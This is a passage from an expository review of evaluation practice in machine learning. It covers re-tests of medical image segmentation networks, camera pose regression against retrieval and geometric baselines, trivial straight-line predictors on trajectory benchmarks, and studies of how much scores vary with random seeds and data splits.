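The bottleneck version beats the original nnU-Net by 0.28 points on average, and the same network without Mamba layers beats it by 0.30. The gain therefore comes from what the two networks share, including the residual U-Net. The encoder version scores lower on average and takes twice as long to train.

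This experiment can support a causal claim because the compared networks share their data, preprocessing, training recipe and almost all of their architecture. The estimated effect is close to zero on all six datasets, which is more informative than a non-significant test alone. On KiTS, the network without Mamba layers scored slightly below the original nnU-Net and 0.24 points below the bottleneck version, but scores varied by about two points from fold to fold, so that dataset alone would not have settled the question. The experiment does not show whether Mamba layers would help with much more training data or in another design.

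Ablations like this matter because the evidence for new architectures often came from only a few datasets. Isensee and colleagues found that 14 recent studies claiming better segmentation used a median of three datasets.

### The suitability ratio

Isensee and colleagues also asked which datasets can show that one method is better than another. For each dataset they calculated a ratio:

suitability = standard deviation between methods / standard deviation within a method.

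The ratio is the spread of the methods' average scores divided by the average spread of a single method's scores across the five folds. On BTCV, the spread is 2.24 points between methods and 2.39 within a method, so the ratio is 0.94. BTCV has only 30 scans, or six per fold, so one or two difficult scans can move a fold's score by several points.

Three of the 19 configurations used Auto3DSeg, a rival framework for automatic configuration, and two of those had very low scores on several datasets. Such low scores increase the spread between methods, so the supplement repeats the calculation without Auto3DSeg.

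| Dataset | Scans | Ratio, all methods | Ratio, without Auto3DSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMOS | 360 | 4.74 | 4.77 |
| KiTS | 489 | 4.35 | 1.63 |
| ACDC | 200 | 3.57 | 1.02 |
| LiTS | 131 | 1.32 | 0.63 |
| BraTS | 1,251 | 1.27 | 0.53 |
| BTCV | 30 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

The paper recommends AMOS, KiTS and ACDC for comparing methods, but only AMOS has a high ratio in both calculations. Unlike BTCV, BraTS has stable scores, but nearly all methods score about 91%, which leaves little difference to measure.

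The ratio mostly shows whether a dataset separates good methods from poor ones. For only the nine configurations of nnU-Net, MedNeXt and STU-Net (a family of scaled-up U-Nets), the published scores give a ratio of about 1.3 on AMOS and 0.8 on KiTS. Comparing two strong networks on KiTS therefore requires more evidence than the headline ratio of 4.35 suggests.

A comparison can still be informative when the ratio is below one. All the methods were tested on the same folds, so a paired comparison would remove the variation they share, but the paper doesn't report the spread of the paired differences. The ratio also compares averages over five folds with the spread of single folds, even though an average of five varies less than a single fold's result.

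Retraining on the same fold with a new random seed changes only the chance elements of training. Moving to another fold also changes all the test scans and a quarter of the training scans. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), which did not deal with medical scans, found that new data splits changed scores more than new model seeds did. If the same is true for BTCV, most of the spread in scores across folds reflects which six scans are in the test set.

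Seeds still matter for small lesions. *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Heavily Imbalanced Lesion Segmentation* used five seeds per method and found that a researcher could reach different conclusions by choosing an unlucky seed for the baseline and a lucky one for the favoured method. The problem was worse when lesions filled only a small share of the scan. The re-test would have needed several seeds per fold to show how likely a method is to win again after retraining.

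### Home advantage and default settings

Isensee and colleagues develop nnU-Net, and 16 of the 19 configurations ran inside it. MedNeXt comes from the same group at the German Cancer Research Center, so its win doesn't show that the comparison was neutral.

Most of the competing networks were already implemented in nnU-Net. SwinUNETR was not, and the team ported it because its instructions for new datasets were incomplete. The port seems to have helped. SwinUNETR scored higher in nnU-Net than in Auto3DSeg on five of the six datasets, even though the Auto3DSeg version started from pretrained weights. On KiTS, it scored 81.27 in nnU-Net and 52.82 in Auto3DSeg. The exception was AMOS, where it scored 83.81 in nnU-Net and 85.05 in Auto3DSeg.

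Default settings are a more serious concern, because Auto3DSeg had won the 2023 KiTS challenge. In a follow-up on one KiTS fold, the team followed an official Auto3DSeg tutorial. Larger patches, finer spacing and longer training raised the score of SegResNet, a convolutional network, from 83.73 to 87.77, above the original nnU-Net's 86.25 on the same fold. But this took about 247 GPU-hours instead of 9, while ResEnc M reached 87.91 in 11 hours. The re-test shows what a user gets from each method without expert tuning, which is also how Paplhám and Franc defended their untuned losses, but it is weaker evidence about what each architecture can achieve.

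In *Touchstone Benchmark*, Bassi, Li and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by inviting inventors to train their own methods on the same 5,195 CT scans, labelled for nine abdominal structures. A team at Johns Hopkins University then tested the 19 resulting algorithms on scans the inventors had not seen: 5,160 from its own hospital and 743 from a Swiss collection. The paper's many authors include the nnU-Net developers, but also the inventors of competing methods.

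| Architecture | Framework | Johns Hopkins, Dice | Swiss scans, Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNeXt | nnU-Net | 89.2 | 80.9 |
| STU-Net L | nnU-Net | 89.0 | 83.0 |
| MedFormer (transformer hybrid) | own | 89.0 | 80.0 |
| U-Net | nnU-Net | 88.9 | 82.3 |
| ResEnc L | nnU-Net | 88.8 | 82.7 |
| Swin UNETR | MONAI | 84.8 | 55.8 |
| UNETR (transformer) | MONAI | 83.3 | 46.8 |
| ResEnc L, corrected labels | nnU-Net | 89.5 | 84.5 |

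The plain U-Net came within 0.3 points of the best architecture on the Johns Hopkins scans and within 0.7 on the Swiss scans. Swin UNETR was far behind on both, although it ran in MONAI, an open-source medical AI framework, rather than in nnU-Net. Default settings are therefore unlikely to explain its weak results in the re-test. However, MedFormer matched the nnU-Net group on the Johns Hopkins scans without using nnU-Net.

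The last row shows how small the differences between the leading architectures are. The training labels had many errors in the aorta. After the organisers corrected most of them, ResEnc L gained 0.7 points at Johns Hopkins and 1.8 on the Swiss scans, with no change to the network. Bassi and colleagues caution that their results can't separate the advantage of convolution from that of nnU-Net's pipeline.

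MICCAI, a leading medical-imaging conference, nearly rejected the re-test. Two of the three reviewers at first recommended rejection, one because the message was not new and the other because the paper proposed no original method. Isensee and colleagues replied that the demand for a new method was itself evidence of the novelty bias they were criticising. One reviewer also objected that the re-test included no diffusion models and no datasets of tubular structures such as blood vessels. The third reviewer, who supported the paper, suspected that convolutional networks did best only because the datasets were small and nearly all the networks started from random weights. Isensee and colleagues limited their claim accordingly in the published version.

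### Transformers after the re-test

In *Primus*, Wald, Roy and colleagues (2025) replaced the transformer layers in nine well-known segmentation networks with a step that passes its input on unchanged, then retrained the networks. Six of the nine lost less than 3% of their performance, and four of those six improved. The networks that clearly needed their transformer layers were among the weakest.

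The team trained the networks on increasing portions of 1,000 CT scans to test whether small datasets were the cause. The benefit of the transformer layers increased with more data in four of the nine networks. Only CoTr outperformed the U-Net baseline, and only with large amounts of data.

They then designed Primus, a network that relies mainly on its transformer. Primus cuts a scan into blocks of 8 × 8 × 8 voxels, which preserve more detail than the 16 × 16 × 16 blocks of earlier designs, and encodes the relative positions of the blocks. The second version, PrimusV2, first passes the scan through a few convolutional layers. The table gives average Dice scores. Wald and colleagues used the first four datasets during development, though not the folds scored here, and did not use the other five until the design was final.

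| Network | Four development datasets | Five new datasets | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNeXt L | 87.98 | 76.72 | 81.72 |
| ResEnc L | 87.80 | 76.44 | 81.48 |
| PrimusV2-M | 87.86 | 76.28 | 81.43 |
| nnU-Net, original | 86.31 | 76.27 | 80.73 |
| SegMamba | 84.67 | 74.72 | 79.14 |
| SwinUNETR | 80.08 | 73.13 | 76.22 |

PrimusV2 matches the updated baselines, so a transformer can compete in this field. On the five new datasets, however, it averages practically the same as the original nnU-Net, and even ResEnc L leads that baseline by less than 0.2 points. Nearly all the progress since the 2018 baseline is on datasets researchers had already chosen for comparing methods.

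Wald and colleagues also ran the removal test on their own design. Without its transformer, PrimusV2's score on the development folds fell from 88.91 to 83.98, so the convolutional layers at the front account for much of its performance. The first version's score fell from 87.85 to 19.78.

### Mamba after the re-test

An independent group in Bern and Geneva reached similar conclusions about Mamba. In *From Claims to Evidence*, Mohammadi Kazaj, Baj and colleagues (2025) trained 15 networks in a modified nnU-Net pipeline on six datasets. Their best Mamba network, which they designed themselves, did not differ significantly from nnU-Net on most of the datasets. Mamba networks took roughly 5 to 20 times as long to train. However, the team used two-dimensional slices and a single split, so the study provides little evidence about the advantage Mamba might have in following long structures through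 a volume.

Other ablations give conflicting results. *MambaClinix* (2024) reports that adding Mamba to a baseline of residual blocks raised the Dice score for one part of brain tumours by 2.83 points. This gain is several times the usual fold-to-fold spread on BraTS in the re-test, but the paper highlights it as its largest. In *Enhancing Medical Image Segmentation via Heat Conduction Equation* (2025), U-Mamba's encoder version led nnU-Net by only 0.23 points on abdominal CT. *LCM-UNet* (2026), a small network for photographs of skin lesions, lost 0.03 points when its designers removed one Mamba block but kept the Mamba layers in three other stages, so the result concerns only that block.

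Some papers still leave out the strongest baseline. *HybridMamba* (2025) compares its network with six others, none of them nnU-Net. It reports a score of 57.76 for MedNeXt on a cancer dataset where SegResNet scores 71.56. MedNeXt beat SegResNet on all six datasets in the re-test, so it may have been poorly configured in the *HybridMamba* comparison.

### Large-scale pretraining

The reviewer's suspicion about pretraining was partly right. In *An OpenMind for 3D medical vision self-supervised learning*, Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2024) collected 114,000 MRI volumes of the head and neck and compared several ways of pretraining on them without labels. A masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of a scan, worked best for segmentation. The table shows average Dice scores on 12 datasets.

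| Network | Random weights, 150 epochs | Random weights, 1,000 epochs | Pretrained, 150 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResEnc L | 68.44 | 70.47 | 70.91 |
| Primus-M | 63.62 | 67.01 | 70.42 |

Pretraining reduced the convolutional network's lead from 3.5 points to 0.5. It improved ResEnc L's score by 2.5 points over a baseline with equally short training, but by only 0.4 over one trained for 1,000 epochs. Reporting only the short baseline would make the gain look about six times as large. Several other pretraining methods improved ResEnc L's score little or not at all, and two of them lowered the transformer's score by more than five points compared with equally short training from random weights.

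Pretraining with labels gives similar average gains. In *MedNeXt-v2*, Roy, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2025) tested seven published pretrained networks on six datasets, alongside networks trained from random weights. They object that pretrained models are often compared only with baselines that had no pretraining. Only four of the 11 earlier pretraining projects they surveyed compared their models with other pretrained models. The table gives Dice scores without and with pretraining, and the pretraining data differ from row to row.

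| Network | Average of six datasets | Organs in children's CT | Brain metastases |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 80.57 → 81.20 | 79.81 → 77.60 | 65.37 → 67.85 |
| ResEnc L | 81.65 → 82.55 | 82.62 → 81.74 | 65.67 → 68.07 |
| MedNeXt | 82.05 → 82.47 | 84.28 → 82.02 | 64.87 → 68.52 |
| MedNeXt-v2 | 82.31 → 82.95 | 84.84 → 83.15 | 64.89 → 69.04 |

Pretraining helped all four networks find metastases but made them worse at segmenting children's organs. The choice of network mattered about as much as pretraining. ResEnc L trained from random weights beat four of the seven pretrained models on average, and MedNeXt-v2 trained from random weights beat five.

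Roy and colleagues' best result, 83.70, came from a pretrained MedNeXt-v2 that used larger patches during fine-tuning. The larger patches added 0.75 points, slightly more than the 0.64 from pretraining. But the comparison doesn't include a MedNeXt-v2 trained from scratch with larger patches, so it can't show how much of the final score depends on pretraining.

Some researchers now deliberately leave nnU-Net out of their comparisons. *GALA-3D* (November 2026), a paper on pretraining, argues that nnU-Net changes the architecture, preprocessing and training recipe together, so a comparison with it would not isolate the effect of pretraining. Its main control is a masked autoencoder with the same encoder, data and training budget, which is a sound way to compare two pretraining methods. But someone choosing a system for a hospital's scans would also need to know whether either method beats a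 well-configured network without pretraining.

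## Camera pose, where direct regression was itself beaten

A camera's pose is its position, given by three coordinates, and its orientation, given by three angles. In visual localisation, a system works out the pose of the camera that took a new photograph of a place, using other photographs of the place whose camera poses are known. Robots and augmented-reality headsets use this to find out where they are.

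Direct regression was the simple baseline for head and body pose, but for camera pose it was the new method, introduced in 2015 by a network called PoseNet. *Understanding the Limitations of CNN-based Absolute Camera Pose Regression* (Sattler, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) compared PoseNet and its successors with a simpler method that finds the most similar stored photograph and copies its pose.

### Regression, retrieval and geometry

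PoseNet passes one photograph through a backbone, and a linear output layer predicts the camera's position and orientation. Each network is trained on photographs of a single scene, so a new scene needs its own network. The loss combines the position and orientation errors, with a weight to balance them.

The retrieval baseline, DenseVLAD, summarises each photograph in 4,096 numbers using handcrafted descriptions of small image patches. It learns nothing about the scene. A second version blends the poses of the 20 or 25 most similar photographs. It chooses weights that sum to one and bring the blend of those photographs' summaries as close as possible to the new photograph's summary, then applies the same weights to the poses.

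Sattler and colleagues also tested Active Search, a geometric method. It matches points in the new photograph to points in a 3D model of the scene, computes candidate poses from a few matches at a time, and keeps the pose that agrees with the most matches.

The table shows their median errors, averaged over the scenes of two benchmarks. Cambridge Landmarks has five outdoor scenes, and 7-Scenes covers small indoor spaces. Street is by far the largest of the Cambridge scenes.

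| Method | Cambridge without Street | Street | 7-Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoseNet | 2.09 m, 6.8° | not reported | 0.44 m, 10.4° |
| PoseNet with geometric loss | 1.63 m, 2.9° | 20.3 m, 25.5° | 0.23 m, 8.1° |
| MapNet | 1.63 m, 3.6° | not reported | 0.21 m, 7.8° |
| AnchorNet | 0.84 m, 2.1° | 7.86 m, 24.2° | 0.09 m, 6.7° |
| Retrieval, nearest photograph | 2.56 m, 7.1° | 5.16 m, 23.5° | 0.26 m, 13.1° |
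| Retrieval, blended | 1.67 m, 4.9° | 15.4 m, 25.7° | 0.24 m, 11.7° |
| Active Search | 0.29 m, 0.6° | 0.85 m, 0.8° | 0.05 m, 2.5° |

Sattler and colleagues conclude that no regression method consistently outperforms retrieval, though some outperform it on many scenes. MapNet had a lower orientation error than blended retrieval on all seven indoor scenes and a lower position error on five. AnchorNet beat blended retrieval on all 12 scenes and lost to the nearest photograph only on Street. However, AnchorNet predicts the camera's offset from every tenth training photograph, so it already uses part of the retrieval approach.

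The gap between regression methods and geometric ones is much clearer. On the four smaller Cambridge scenes, the position error of Active Search, a geometric method, is about a third of AnchorNet's and less than a fifth of MapNet's.

Retrieval also did well on scenes where handcrafted descriptions should struggle. On TUM LSI, an indoor dataset with blank walls and repeating structures, blended retrieval had a median error of 0.49 m, compared with 1.31 m for the best regression network tested. On photographs taken from a car, two versions of MapNet beat retrieval on a 1.1 km route but did much worse on a 9.6 km route.

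### Why regression can behave like retrieval

Sattler and colleagues explain these results through the network's last layer, which computes

predicted pose = *b* + *α*₁*p*₁ + *α*₂*p*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*p*ₙ.

The constant *b* and the "base poses" *p* are fixed after training, and the photograph determines only the coefficients *α*. Suppose someone takes all the training photographs while walking along a straight pavement. The network can fit them perfectly with a *b* on the pavement and base positions that only shift the prediction along it. Every prediction then lies on the pavement, even for a photograph taken from the middle of the road.

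The team tested a similar case on an escalator, recording training images on the way up and test images on the way down in another lane, with the camera still facing upwards. PoseNet and MapNet placed the test images on or near the training path, while Active Search handled the change of lane well.

Subtracting the formula for a similar training photograph from the formula for the new one gives the link to retrieval:

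new pose = training photograph's predicted pose + Σ (change in *α*) × *p*.

Retrieval copies a training pose without correcting it. A network that has not learned a reliable correction also predicts a pose close to a training pose.

The algebra alone proves little, because it applies to any network with a linear last layer, including those that estimate age or head pose. Sattler and colleagues accept that such a network could learn accurate camera poses from enough data. To see how much extra data helps, they rendered more views of a shop front from a 3D model, increasing the training set from 203 images to as many as 9,412. MapNet's median position error fell from 1.07 m to 0.33 m, and blended retrieval's fell from 0.89 m to 0.38 m. Active Search had an error of 0.01 m with the original 203 images.

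### Answers from the regression side

Ng, Lopez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *Reassessing the Limitations of CNN Methods for Camera Pose Regression*, blame regression's limitations on the training poses. On Street, the training cameras face mostly in four directions, 90 degrees apart, so a network learns little about the angles in between. They rendered views from additional poses and trained a network to predict the offset between a new photograph and the most similar stored one. This was the first regression method to beat retrieval on Street, with an error of 3.85 m and 7.2°. On the other four scenes its error averaged 0.44 m, much closer to Active Search's 0.29 m than to blended retrieval's 1.67 m. But the method improves on retrieval by starting with a retrieved photograph, so its results don't show that regression from a single image can beat retrieval.

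Li, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Data Diversity Improves Visual Localization*, estimated pose from a single image. They rendered training views with varied poses and lighting, and trained the network to extract similar features from real and rendered images. The average error on the same four scenes was 0.56 m and 1.3°. The position error was about a third of blended retrieval's in 2019, but still well above the 0.21 m of ACE, in which a network predicts 3D scene points and a geometric solver computes the pose from them.

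Their tables have no retrieval baseline. Retrieval could also use the rendered views, and such views more than halved its error in the shop-front experiment. The backbone matters too. On one scene, replacing VGG-16 with EfficientNet-B0 reduced the error from 1.74 m to 1.03 m, which is half of the total reduction from 1.74 m to 0.33 m.

Li and colleagues tested whether their network merely copies training poses. They removed every real and rendered view within 80 cm and 2.5° of the test camera, and the median error rose only from 33 cm and 1.3° to 49 cm and 2.2°. Copying the nearest remaining pose would give an error of at least 80 cm or 2.5°, so the network was not just copying, although blending several poses might give similar errors.

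Other teams have reintroduced geometry into pose regression. *GRLoc* (2025) regresses geometric quantities and calculates the pose from them. *Map-Relative Pose Regression for Visual Re-Localization* (Chen, Cavallari and colleagues, 2024) feeds the 3D points predicted by ACE's network into a pose regressor trained on 450 scenes. On the outdoor Wayspots dataset, this method estimated the pose to within 10 cm and 5° for 47.2% of images, compared with 52.2% for ACE and 5.3% for PoseNet. When the team trained the same architecture from scratch on each scene, as PoseNet does, it reached only 0.7%.

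Retrieval has become a standard part of the most accurate regression systems. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained *Reloc3r* on about eight million image pairs to predict the pose of one image relative to another. Dang and Li (2026) give their network, *MultiLoc*, ten retrieved photographs and their poses. *MultiLoc*'s average error over five Cambridge scenes, with the Great Court scene in place of Street, is 0.29 m, compared with 0.55 m for *Reloc3r*, 0.26 m for ACE and 0.08 m for the most accurate matching method in their comparison.

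Weak baselines are still used. On four Cambridge scenes, *Cov2Pose* (2026) compares its results only with PoseNet and two PoseNet variants, all of which have higher average position errors than blended retrieval.

7-Scenes also has two sets of reference poses, and *DAC-MACE* (2026) warns that scores against different sets are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues list a refined version of their system with an average error of 2.97 cm under one set and 0.60 cm under the other. The usual threshold of 5 cm and 5° also no longer separates the best methods. *ULF-Loc* (2026), which reports an average error of 0.7 cm, describes that threshold as saturated and uses stricter ones.

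### A straight line against learned models

A baseline that ignores the images can reveal a benchmark's weakness. *A Straight Line Is Not a Camera Pose* (Shi, 2026) audited benchmarks for a related task, recovering a camera's path from a video without a map of the scene. Its trivial predictor assumes that the camera moves in a straight line at constant speed.

A model for this task often cannot determine the true scale or coordinate system, so the evaluation shifts, rotates and rescales the predicted path to fit the true one as closely as possible. The absolute trajectory error (ATE) is the root-mean-square distance that remains between the predicted and true positions.

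The main benchmark is 14 Sintel clips of 20 to 50 frames each. Shi ran 11 recent models on it, and the table below lists six of them with the line. Errors are in scene units for Sintel and in metres for the other two datasets. The last column gives Shi's repaired score, explained later.

| Predictor | Sintel, ATE | TUM, ATE | ScanNet, ATE | Sintel, repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π³ | 0.082 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.131 |
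| Straight line | 0.092 | 0.148 | 0.232 | 0.540 |
| Depth Anything 3 Giant | 0.112 | 0.012 | 0.032 | 0.163 |
| π³X | 0.113 | 0.011 | 0.030 | 0.171 |
| VGGT | 0.171 | 0.012 | 0.035 | 0.204 |
| CUT3R | 0.211 | 0.044 | 0.097 | 0.262 |
| MapAnything | 0.226 | 0.029 | 0.053 | 0.248 |

On Sintel, the line beat 10 of the 11 models and 85 of 110 methods with published scores. On Lightspeed, a benchmark of synthetic clips, it beat 5 of 9 models. Every model beat it on the TUM, ScanNet, DyCheck and ADT benchmarks.

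A method can therefore lose to a trivial baseline because the method is weak or because the benchmark separates methods poorly. On Cambridge Landmarks, regression was weak, since Active Search was far more accurate on the same photographs. The Sintel result is mostly due to the benchmark, since on TUM the same models are about 3 to 13 times as accurate as the line.

The difference comes from the shape of the true camera paths. A straight line at constant speed explains 99% of the variation in position in a typical Sintel or Lightspeed clip, but only 51% on TUM and 67% on ScanNet. Anyone can calculate this share before running a model, whereas the suitability ratio for medical datasets requires trained methods to calculate.

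Sintel is still useful for identifying some better methods. LASER and UniQuery4R, which Shi added later, have errors of 0.064 and 0.033. A few failures dominate the average over clips, which also exaggerates the line's success. π³X beat the line on 10 of the 14 clips but has a higher mean error. A geometric mean reduces the influence of such failures, but the line still beats eight of the 11 models by that measure.

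### How alignment flatters the line

In an invented example, a camera moves 4 m forward over five frames while drifting sideways in a gentle arc. A model recovers the arc exactly but gets the forward speed wrong. The trivial predictor, without using the images, outputs a line pointing straight up at 7 m per frame. Alignment rotates that line to point forward, shrinks it to 1 m per frame and moves it to the middle of the arc.

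| Frame | True position (forward, sideways) | Model before alignment | Trivial line after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0.2, 0 | 0, 0.2 |
| 2 | 1, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.3 | 1, 0.2 |
| 3 | 2, 0.4 | 2, 0.4 | 2, 0.2 |
| 4 | 3, 0.3 | 3.4, 0.3 | 3, 0.2 |
| 5 | 4, 0 | 3.8, 0 | 4, 0.2 |

The line is off by 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 m, which gives an ATE of 0.17 m. The model's ATE after its own alignment is 0.28 m. The line's direction, speed and starting point were all fitted to the true path during evaluation, and they are almost all there is to get right on this path. If the camera turned a right-angled corner after 2 m, the line's ATE would be 0.53 m.

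"Straightening" a model's output exploits the same weakness. It moves every predicted position part of the way towards the straight line that best fits the predicted path. Moving positions halfway lowered the mean ATE of each of the 11 models on Sintel, though for π³ only from 0.082 to 0.081. One small model improved from 0.180 to 0.121 and overtook VGGT without using any more information from the images. On TUM and ScanNet, straightening made every model worse.

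Shi derives when straightening a model's predicted trajectory halfway reduces its error. Let *S* be the line's ATE and *N* the part of the model's error that a straight line at constant speed cannot explain. If the two are uncorrelated and the alignment stays fixed, halfway straightening changes that part of the squared error from *N*² to (*S*² + *N*²)/4, so it helps when *S* is less than √3 × *N*. In the example, *S* is 0.17 m and *N* is 0.27 m, and halfway straightening reduces the model's ATE to 0.16 m, slightly better than the line.

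### Repairing the score

ATE also ignores which way the camera points. If a model predicts that a forward-facing camera slid sideways, ATE doesn't penalize the error, because alignment rotates the path back. When Shi rotated the models' paths by 30° but kept the camera orientations, ATE did not change. But the error on a direct geometric check, which uses the predicted poses to locate fixed scene points in another frame, rose by 8 to 13 pixels on Sintel.

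The proposed repair, pose-anchored ATE, chooses the rotation that best aligns the predicted camera orientations with the true ones, then fits only the scale and shift to the positions. On Sintel, this ranks the line below all 11 models and mostly preserves the models' order. The metric needs predicted orientations and does not remove the advantage of straight paths. If the camera in the example always faced forward, a trivial predictor that assumed forward motion would still score 0.17 m. Shi therefore recommends also reporting how straight a benchmark's paths are.

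The same problem can arise wherever an evaluation aligns predictions before scoring them. In Shi's tests, predicting the same average body shape for everyone beat five of nine published methods on SSP-3D, a body-shape benchmark, and predicting the same average face beat eight of 21 on NoW, a face-reconstruction benchmark. The four methods that beat the average body shape were the ones trained specifically to estimate shape.

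## How much scores change with the random seed

Many of the leads in the earlier sections are only a few tenths of a point, and many come from a single training run per method. Such a lead could disappear on retraining if scores vary by a similar amount when only the random seed changes.

### Ten thousand seeds on CIFAR-10

*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) measured how much scores vary with the seed. (The title includes the PyTorch command that sets the seed.) Picard trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 30 seconds with each of 10,000 seeds, and for twice as long with each of 500 seeds. On ImageNet, Picard fine-tuned three pretrained networks with 50 seeds each.

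| Experiment | Seeds | Mean accuracy in % | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02 | 0.23 | 89.01 | 90.83 | 1.82 |
| CIFAR-10, long training | 500 | 90.70 | 0.20 | 90.14 | 91.41 | 1.27 |
| ImageNet, supervised ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.48 | 0.10 | 75.25 | 75.69 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet, self-supervised ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.15 | 0.08 | 74.98 | 75.35 | 0.37 |
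| ImageNet, self-supervised transformer | 50 | 76.83 | 0.11 | 76.63 | 77.09 | 0.46 |

After epoch 25 of the long CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy stopped rising and the spread between seeds stayed the same, so training even longer would probably not have reduced the spread.

Picard emphasises the ranges because a gain of 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 or 0.5 on ImageNet can be used to argue for publication at a selective conference. But the range grows with the number of seeds, while the standard deviation does not. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected range is 4.5 standard deviations for 50 seeds, 6.1 for 500 and 7.7 for 10,000. That predicts ranges of 0.45 points for the supervised ResNet-50, 1.2 for the long CIFAR-10 runs and 1.8 for the short ones, almost exactly what Picard found. So the extreme scores are about what ordinary variation produces in so many attempts, and they don't show that a few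 seeds are special.

Two runs with arbitrary seeds are much closer together. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation 1.41 times that of a single run, so 95% of pairs differ by less than 2.8 times the single-run standard deviation. That is about 0.55 points for the long CIFAR-10 runs and 0.28 for the supervised ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A half-point lead on ImageNet is unlikely to come from the seed alone, unless someone has tried many seeds or variants.

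The ImageNet figures may understate how much accuracy varies between seeds. All 50 runs of a network started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed affected only the new classification layer and the training process. Picard expects more variation in networks trained from scratch. But Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch and also found that accuracy varied by about 0.1 points between seeds.

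Another limitation is that the CIFAR-10 network was only about as accurate as the best networks of 2016. More accurate networks might vary less, but Picard cites 50 runs with accuracies ranging from 93.7% to 94.5%. By the same bell-curve reasoning, their standard deviation was about 0.18 points, only slightly lower than Picard's 0.20.

### The best of several seeds

Reporting the best score from five training runs with different random seeds overstates a network's average performance. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A single run has a 13% chance of scoring more than 1.13 standard deviations above the mean, but the best of five has a 50% chance.

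| Number of runs | Expected lead of the best run over the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.3 points, reporting the best of five runs instead of their mean raises the score by about 0.35 points on average. This bias largely cancels if the baseline also gets five runs with a similar spread, but not if its score comes from a single run. The same effect helps explain why the best head-pose runs looked better than the median ones.

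Researchers can select lucky seeds without meaning to. Suppose a researcher tries ten small changes to a network, trains each version once, and none of the changes has any effect. The best version will still score about 1.5 standard deviations above the network's true average. Picard argues that this trial and error is an implicit search over seeds, and that peer review extends the search across the field. Major vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and papers with higher scores are more likely to be accepted. Picard thinks that the published methods work but that many of their results are overstated.

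### Variation from data and tuning

The seed is only one source of variation. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared several sources on five tasks:

- classifying CIFAR-10 photographs with a VGG-11 network;
- segmenting photographs from Pascal VOC, a collection of 2,913 labelled images, with a ResNet-18 backbone;
- judging whether a film review is positive, with the language model BERT;
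- judging whether one piece of text follows from another, also with BERT;
- predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to a molecule of the immune system.

The team ran 200 trainings for each source of variation within training, changing only that source. To vary the data, they used the bootstrap, drawing training examples at random with replacement and taking test examples from those left over. They measured variation from tuning by repeating the whole hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three search methods, allowing up to 200 trials per search. The experiments took about eight GPU-years in total.

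The choice of data caused the most variance (the squared standard deviation). The network's starting weights generally caused less than half as much. The order of the training examples had an effect similar to that of the starting weights, and on average the hyperparameter search did too. These contributions interact, so adding them up does not give the total variance.

Researchers often train a network several times, changing only the starting weights. These results suggest that this isn't enough, because it leaves out the variation from the data split, which is the largest source, and from hyperparameters, which is about as large as the variation from starting weights. Much of the variation from data comes from the limited size of the test set (see the next section).

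Publishing a seed doesn't guarantee that someone else can reproduce the score. Even with every seed fixed, Bouthillier and colleagues could not get identical results from repeated runs of the segmentation task, and they generally got different results on different GPU models and with different versions of PyTorch.

### A cheaper way to average over chance

Ideally, every repetition would use a new data split, new seeds and a new hyperparameter search. With ten repetitions and 50 settings per search, that takes 500 training runs. Another option is to search once, keep the chosen settings, and randomise everything else in each repetition, which takes about 60 runs.

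The drawback is that all the repetitions depend on the same search. If their scores have variance *σ*² and correlation *ρ*, the average of *k* repetitions has variance

*σ*²/*k* + *ρσ*² × (*k* − 1)/*k*.

Repeating runs makes their average more precise, but correlation between the runs limits the gain. With a correlation of 0.2, the average of 100 runs is less precise than the average of five independent ones. Randomising more sources of variation lowers the correlation, so it can make the average more precise.

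Bouthillier and colleagues tested this with up to 100 repetitions. When they varied only the starting weights, the average was never more precise than the average of about two repetitions of the ideal procedure. Varying only the data matched the precision of two to ten ideal repetitions, and varying everything except the hyperparameters matched that of two to 100, depending on the task. For 100 repetitions, the faster procedure took 21 hours and the ideal one took 1,070, about 51 times as long.

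The value of two at the lower end means that, on some tasks, relying on a single hyperparameter search limits precision so much that 100 repetitions barely help. The confidence intervals in the image-retrieval re-test have this weakness.

### The probability that one method beats another

Bouthillier and colleagues also propose a test based on the probability that method A scores higher than method B in a single run of each. They estimate it as the share of pairs of runs that A wins. To get a confidence interval, they draw new sets of pairs from the observed ones, with replacement, and recalculate the share each time. They accept A as better if the interval meets two conditions:

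- its lower end is above 0.5, so that chance alone is an unlikely explanation;
- its upper end is above 0.75, so that the data are compatible with an improvement large enough to matter.

If A wins 20 of 29 pairs, its share is 69% and the interval runs from about 52% to 86%, so A passes. The second condition is lenient because it doesn't require the estimate itself to reach 75%. For independent runs with equal spread, a winning probability of 75% corresponds to a lead of about one standard deviation.

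To compare decision rules, the team simulated scores using the variances from the five tasks.

| Rule | False positives | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Compare averages of 50 runs with a fixed threshold | below 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

Averaging looks worse than a single run in the second row because the threshold was about two standard deviations, the size of a typical published improvement. The rule therefore rejected almost every smaller gain, however precisely 50 runs had measured it. An ordinary t-test sets its threshold according to the spread and the number of runs. With 50 independent runs per method, it would detect a lead of one standard deviation more than 99% of the time. The simulation is stronger evidence against single runs and fixed thresholds than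 for this particular test.

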